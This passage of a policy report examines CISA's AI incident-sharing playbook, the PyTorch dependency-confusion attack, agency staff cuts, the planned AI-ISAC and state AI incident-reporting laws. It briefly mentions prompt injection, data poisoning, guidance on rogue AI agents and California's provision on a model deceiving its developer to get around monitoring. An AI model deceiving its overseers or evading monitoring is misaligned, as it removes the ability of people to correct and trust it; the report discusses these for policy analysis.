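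The missing liability protection affects general discussion more than reports of specific attacks. If a company gives CISA a malicious domain or an adversarial prompt, the 2015 law can protect the company even if no council is involved. But if its head of security tells a council that staff cannot monitor the company's AI systems properly, the law may not cover much of that remark, because it may be neither an indicator nor a defensive measure. The council's records also remain open to FOIA requests, according to a commentary in CyberScoop, whereas indicators shared under the 2015 law are exempt. A cautious company would therefore share technical details through CISA's reporting channels rather than with a council.

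### What CISA does with a report

Checklist 1 of the playbook covers how CISA should handle the information a company sends. The company marks the information with a Traffic Light Protocol colour and states any limits on passing it on. It can also ask CISA to share the information without naming the company.

The 2015 law requires a company that receives an indicator to respect any lawful restrictions the sender placed on it. This gives the handling instructions some legal weight among private recipients, which the TLP colours alone would not have. The restrictions can also limit warnings, because CISA cannot use information marked TLP:RED to warn a whole industry unless the sender agrees.

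Removing the sender's name from a report may not hide who sent it. Only a few companies build the largest models, so a description of an unusual architecture or an unreleased version could identify one of them. A company that wants to stay anonymous also has to check the technical details, and may need to leave out some of the facts that would help other users most.

CISA first validates the information and removes details that identify victims. Analysts then enrich it with context from other sources. If a company reports one suspicious domain, for instance, analysts might find that the same attacker controls several more. This is one of the best reasons to report an incident that looks minor, since a company sees only the attacks on its own systems and its customers', while CISA can compare reports from many companies.

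CISA can then use the result to warn other organisations and to block federal civilian agencies' computers from connecting to a malicious domain. Blocking works well against attacks that need a fixed address, but it does little against a prompt injection, because the attacker can type the prompt into a public product from anywhere. In that case the developer has to change the product, and CISA helps most by reaching the right developer quickly.

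### Early sharing and enhanced coordination

The playbook uses the case of Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software, to show the value of early sharing. In 2020, an outside researcher found that anyone could register for an account on the server that held the company's private code. The code included passwords and keys to cloud storage that held about 70,000 videos and copies of the company's applications. Someone with that access might have been able to tamper with training data. The flaw was an ordinary configuration mistake, and a company that learned of a similar one could warn others before an attacker used it. The 2015 law covers such a warning because a vulnerability qualifies even if it has caused no harm.

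When routine sharing is not enough, CISA can move to enhanced coordination, which adds meetings, dedicated channels and joint analysis. The playbook illustrates this with an attack on PyTorch, an open-source library that many developers use to build AI models.

Developers who want the newest features can install a "nightly" version of PyTorch, which changes every day and depends on several smaller packages. PyTorch's developers kept one of these, torchtriton, on their own server. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the Python Package Index, the main public store of Python software. The standard installation tool prioritized the public store, so it fetched the attacker's package instead of the real one. Security researchers call this dependency confusion.

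The package collected passwords, keys and other files from Linux computers and sent them to a domain that the attacker controlled. Anyone who installed the nightly version on Linux in the usual way between 25 and 30 December was at risk, but the stable version was unaffected. PyTorch's developers removed the dependency, renamed it, and reserved the old name on the public store so that nobody could use it for the same attack.

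No single organisation could have handled all of this well. PyTorch's developers knew which versions were affected, and the operators of the package index could remove the file. Cloud companies could look for customers whose machines were contacting the attacker's domain, while AI companies had to work out which keys they had lost. If each had emailed CISA separately, the agency would have spent time relaying questions between them. A shared channel would have let them answer one another directly while CISA blocked the domain for federal agencies. The attack came between Christmas and New Year, when an up-to-date contact list would have been especially useful.

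CISA makes no firm commitment to do any of this. The playbook sets no deadline for the agency to validate a report, warn others or start enhanced coordination, and it does not guarantee the sender a reply. The 2015 law, in the text on GovInfo, creates no duty to warn or act on receiving an indicator, and it gives a company that shares one no right to similar information in return. CISA has also lost staff since it wrote the playbook, which makes it harder to provide this voluntary help.

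Some flexibility is reasonable because analysts may need days to confirm a complicated attack, and a fixed deadline could encourage hasty warnings. But CISA could have promised to acknowledge each report within a day or two without promising a result. The malicious PyTorch package was available for only five days, so a warning that took the weeks or months Sam Kinch complained of would have come too late to prevent any installations.

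## What happened to the playbook under the Trump administration?

CISA does not appear to have withdrawn or revised the playbook. But the agency has lost about a third of its staff, and the Trump administration has planned or set up several other ways for AI companies to share information with the government.

### The document and its community

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's main order on AI. The playbook lists that order as a resource, so one of its references was outdated within a week of publication. The revocation did not affect the playbook's legal basis, which consists of acts of Congress that a president cannot repeal by executive order.

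The announcement of the playbook was still on CISA's website in June 2025, but the agency did little to direct readers to the document. In September 2025, CISA's *JCDC Plans & Resources* listed the AI tabletop exercise and JCDC's work on pipelines, remote management software and water utilities, but not the playbook. The exercise page still called the playbook forthcoming, so a visitor who started there could have concluded that CISA never finished it.

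The promised updates do not seem to have appeared. Sam Kinch, writing in CyberScoop soon after publication, had expected them throughout 2025. A light revision could have removed the reference to the revoked order and corrected the name of the developer in the MathGPT example, and a fuller one could have added the origin of training data to the checklist.

There is also no public record of JCDC.AI holding a meeting or exercise after January 2025. The group may have met without announcing it, because JCDC does most of its work in private calls and Slack channels. The lack of exercises is stronger evidence of inactivity, because CISA publicised both exercises in 2024 and its advisers had asked JCDC to hold at least two a year, though not necessarily on AI.

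### The cuts to CISA and JCDC

More than a third of CISA's workforce left in 2025 through layoffs, buyouts and early retirement, according to Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency*. The agency had about 3,400 employees when it published the playbook, so more than 1,100 people left. DHS reportedly reassigned others to immigration work. The trade news site Cybersecurity Dive reported in June 2026 that many of the agency's AI security experts were among those who left.

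The cuts seem to have had little to do with AI. A source familiar with Trump's thinking said in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (May 2026) that Trump associates CISA with its former director Chris Krebs, who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. CISA's AI work suffered anyway, as its chief AI officer left in 2025 and the agency had not replaced her by the time of the article.

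JCDC's largest known loss came in July 2025, when CISA's contract with the technology firm ICF expired. Three people told Cybersecurity Dive about the lapse on condition of anonymity. One said that JCDC went from more than 100 ICF contractors to 10, and another confirmed that more than 100 had left. CISA could keep the last 10 only with emergency funding, which it had to renew every two weeks and which would run out on 30 September.

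JCDC has few federal employees, so contractors did much of its daily work, including writing memos, arranging meetings and keeping in touch with more than 100 other agencies. The playbook relies on this kind of work. During enhanced coordination, for instance, someone has to open the shared channel, find the right people at each company and get them onto a call. JCDC had few staff to spare. Participants had already complained in 2024 that it had too few technical experts.

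CISA's spokesperson, Marci McCarthy, replied that the agency was returning to its core authorities and "eliminating waste and saving taxpayer dollars". She also said it was taking steps to avoid any effect on operations, but CISA would not say what those steps were. The anonymous sources instead blamed a delay in approving contracts. Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, required her office to approve almost every contract in the department. A one-year extension for ICF was awaiting approval there, reportedly along with over a thousand similar requests. If that is right, JCDC lost most of its contractors because of a backlog rather than a decision that their work was wasteful.

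Neither of Axios' 2026 articles reports that DHS restored the contract. An industry source told Axios that the departures during the wider cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. After the first exercise in 2024, JCDC's associate director had said its main result was better contacts on both sides, so the cuts seem to have undone part of what the exercises achieved.

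CISA has since begun trying to rebuild its workforce. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then its head of cybersecurity, said it was working with DHS headquarters to fill vacancies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. By May, Andersen was acting director and the agency planned to hire more than 300 people for "mission critical" jobs, less than a third of the number who had left. The president's budget proposal, however, included cuts of up to $707 million and 766 full-time posts.

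CISA was still recovering in October, when it promised in a new strategic plan to deepen its partnerships (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). An internal memo of 2 November listed leading national cyber defense and securing key infrastructure among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027. Andersen also wanted CISA to study how failures in one kind of infrastructure could affect another (Geller, 2026, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*). A company using the playbook could help with that, since the playbook's checklist covers effects on suppliers and critical infrastructure.

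### The planned sharing center for AI

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for an information sharing and analysis center for AI, or AI-ISAC. The plan gave the job of creating it to DHS, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC devoted to a technology instead of a sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

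The planned AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC) is the administration's closest project to the playbook. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* describes a formal channel for threat intelligence, vulnerabilities and incident reports tied to AI systems, similar to what JCDC.AI already offered. The main difference may be who runs it. Companies in a member-run ISAC can warn one another without first going through a federal agency, and they would lose less if that agency shrank.

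In February 2026, officials had still not decided whether the AI-ISAC would work this way. Andersen said that a draft memo with several options was circulating within the government, and that officials were looking for the right balance between government and industry leadership. He gave no launch date. The administration wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, but also to avoid creating something so unsatisfactory that companies would set up a parallel group. Both concerns are reasonable, but they had left AI companies without the new center more than six months after the plan.

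As of July 2026, there was still no public sign that the AI-ISAC had launched, and the latest article on CyberScoop's page about it was from February. The center is therefore best treated as a plan, unlike ANCHOR-CI, which DHS has launched.

The Action Plan also instructed CISA to revise its *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks*, which are separate from the JCDC playbook. CISA wrote them in 2021 to tell federal civilian agencies how to handle incidents on their own networks. The revision was to add considerations for AI systems and require agencies' security chiefs to consult their chief AI officers, among others. It would help an agency respond to an attack on its own chatbot, but would not cover what AI companies should send to JCDC.

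### The June 2026 order and flaws found by AI

By 2026 the administration had shifted its attention towards attacks that use AI. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos could quickly find weaknesses in ordinary software, and officials feared that criminals or foreign governments would use similar models against banks and hospitals. Axios reported that CISA did not get initial access to Mythos, although other agencies did.

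A May draft of an executive order on AI security proposed a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities and their fixes. The Treasury would set it up with help from CISA, the White House and the National Security Agency. Axios noted that this would be a change for CISA, which has the central role in identifying and warning about exploitable flaws.

In June, Trump signed an order making CISA, the Treasury and the NSA jointly responsible for setting up a classified process for testing AI models, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The order also covers access to defensive tools and, where appropriate, advanced models for organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks. The Brennan Center doubted whether CISA was in a fit state to help. Andersen insisted to reporters that the agency was ready for a leading role, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

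In July the White House announced a group that would bring together AI developers and providers of essential services, to fulfil the June order. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that members would share vulnerabilities found by advanced AI systems and coordinate their responses.

The group has mostly the same members as JCDC.AI but covers a different subject. It handles cases such as an AI model finding a flaw in a hospital's patient records software, while the playbook covers cases such as an attacker poisoning the hospital's own AI system. The two overlap when a model finds a flaw in software used to build AI, such as PyTorch. A developer could reasonably report that flaw to either group, and the people who need the warning might be members of only one.

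### Guidance on rogue agents

CISA has continued to work on AI incidents with other agencies. In October 2026, it joined NIST and the NSA in publishing ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent goes rogue (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

The October practices' definition of an incident includes a type of event that the playbook's definition largely leaves out. Like the playbook, the practices let the company decide whether to report.

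More guidance may follow. In its workshop slides from earlier in 2026, NIST proposed one project to update incident response practices for attacks on AI, and another to write recommendations for misuse and malfunction that threaten national security or public safety. NIST also asked in the slides whether existing guidance is sufficient and whether incidents involving AI differ from other incidents. Lucas had raised the second question after the September 2024 exercise, and the government was evidently still working on it.

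### A task force without CISA in view

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". According to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society groups. This role resembles the one CISA had given JCDC.AI, but it covers much more than incident reports.

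A month later, CISA was still absent from public discussion of the task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The agency may have contributed in private, so its absence from announcements does not prove that the White House excluded it, but a company deciding whom to call about an attack has to rely on public information.

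Trump's AI task force met on 12 November and discussed how to get infrastructure providers to describe AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The playbook had addressed the same fear by citing the 2015 law. That law was about to expire again (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). Only Congress can renew its protections, though the White House can encourage companies to report attacks.

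### Duties to report

While federal agencies relied on voluntary reports, California and New York passed laws that require some AI developers to report serious incidents. The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will add a third reporting requirement once CISA's implementing rule takes effect.

| | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
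| Playbook | Any company that chooses to | AI cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities | None | Published January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Such developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
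| CIRCIA | Infrastructure companies covered by the rule | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours for payments | Rule still unfinished in February 2026 |

The state laws cover much less of the playbook's subject than their names suggest. Under SB 53, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only if it results in death or bodily injury, although the theft alone is clearly a breach of confidentiality under the playbook. The provision also would not cover the stolen key in the MathGPT case or the malicious PyTorch package.

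In another respect, SB 53 covers more than the playbook. Its critical safety incidents include losing control of a model, if this causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The playbook's definition would probably miss both if no outsider had interfered with the model. The Claude actions that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 hurt nobody, so they would not count as a loss of control under SB 53.

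Developers send SB 53 reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the state can learn from them how often serious failures occur. The playbook is meant to get technical details to other potential victims while they can still act, and a report that arrives two weeks later is of limited use for that. A developer that has met its duty in California may still have a good reason to email JCDC.

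CIRCIA could come closer to the playbook because its reports will go to CISA. The agency proposed a rule in 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it. In February 2026 Andersen said he hoped for an announcement within a couple of weeks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The proposed rule would cover larger companies across the critical infrastructure sectors. AI is not its own sector, but the rule could cover large AI developers as part of the information technology sector.

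CIRCIA would still leave much information to voluntary sharing. It concerns incidents that have caused substantial harm or disruption, while the playbook also covers failed attacks, suspicious behaviour and flaws that nobody has exploited. A bank that finds poisoned examples in a dataset before training on it would have no substantial incident to report under CIRCIA, but its warning could help other banks avoid such an incident.

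### Evidence of use

There is little public evidence that companies have used the playbook. CISA does not appear to have published a count of the AI incidents or vulnerabilities reported under it, and no audit of it seems to be public. The known endorsements date from its launch, and several came from companies that had helped write it. They show that those companies liked the text, but not that anyone later submitted a completed checklist.

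Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, told Congress in January 2026 that the agency had triaged more than 30,000 incidents in the previous year and supported more than 4,000 victims, according to Axios. These totals do not separate AI incidents from the rest. Separating them may have been hard, since staff would have had to search the portal's free-text boxes to find them.

Successful use of the playbook could also be hard for outsiders to see. A company that reports an attack in confidence has little reason to publicize it, and the 2015 law exempts qualifying reports from public records requests. But CISA could publish how many reports it receives each year, and how many warnings it issues as a result, without naming any company.

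The closest thing to an outside assessment of the playbook is the Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), which covers a wider problem. It reports that multiple experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge, and it lists better sharing of threat information among 16 options for policymakers. The experts were discussing defenders who use AI tools, not assessing the playbook, but their complaint suggests that sharing was still inadequate in a closely related field almost two years after CISA published the playbook.
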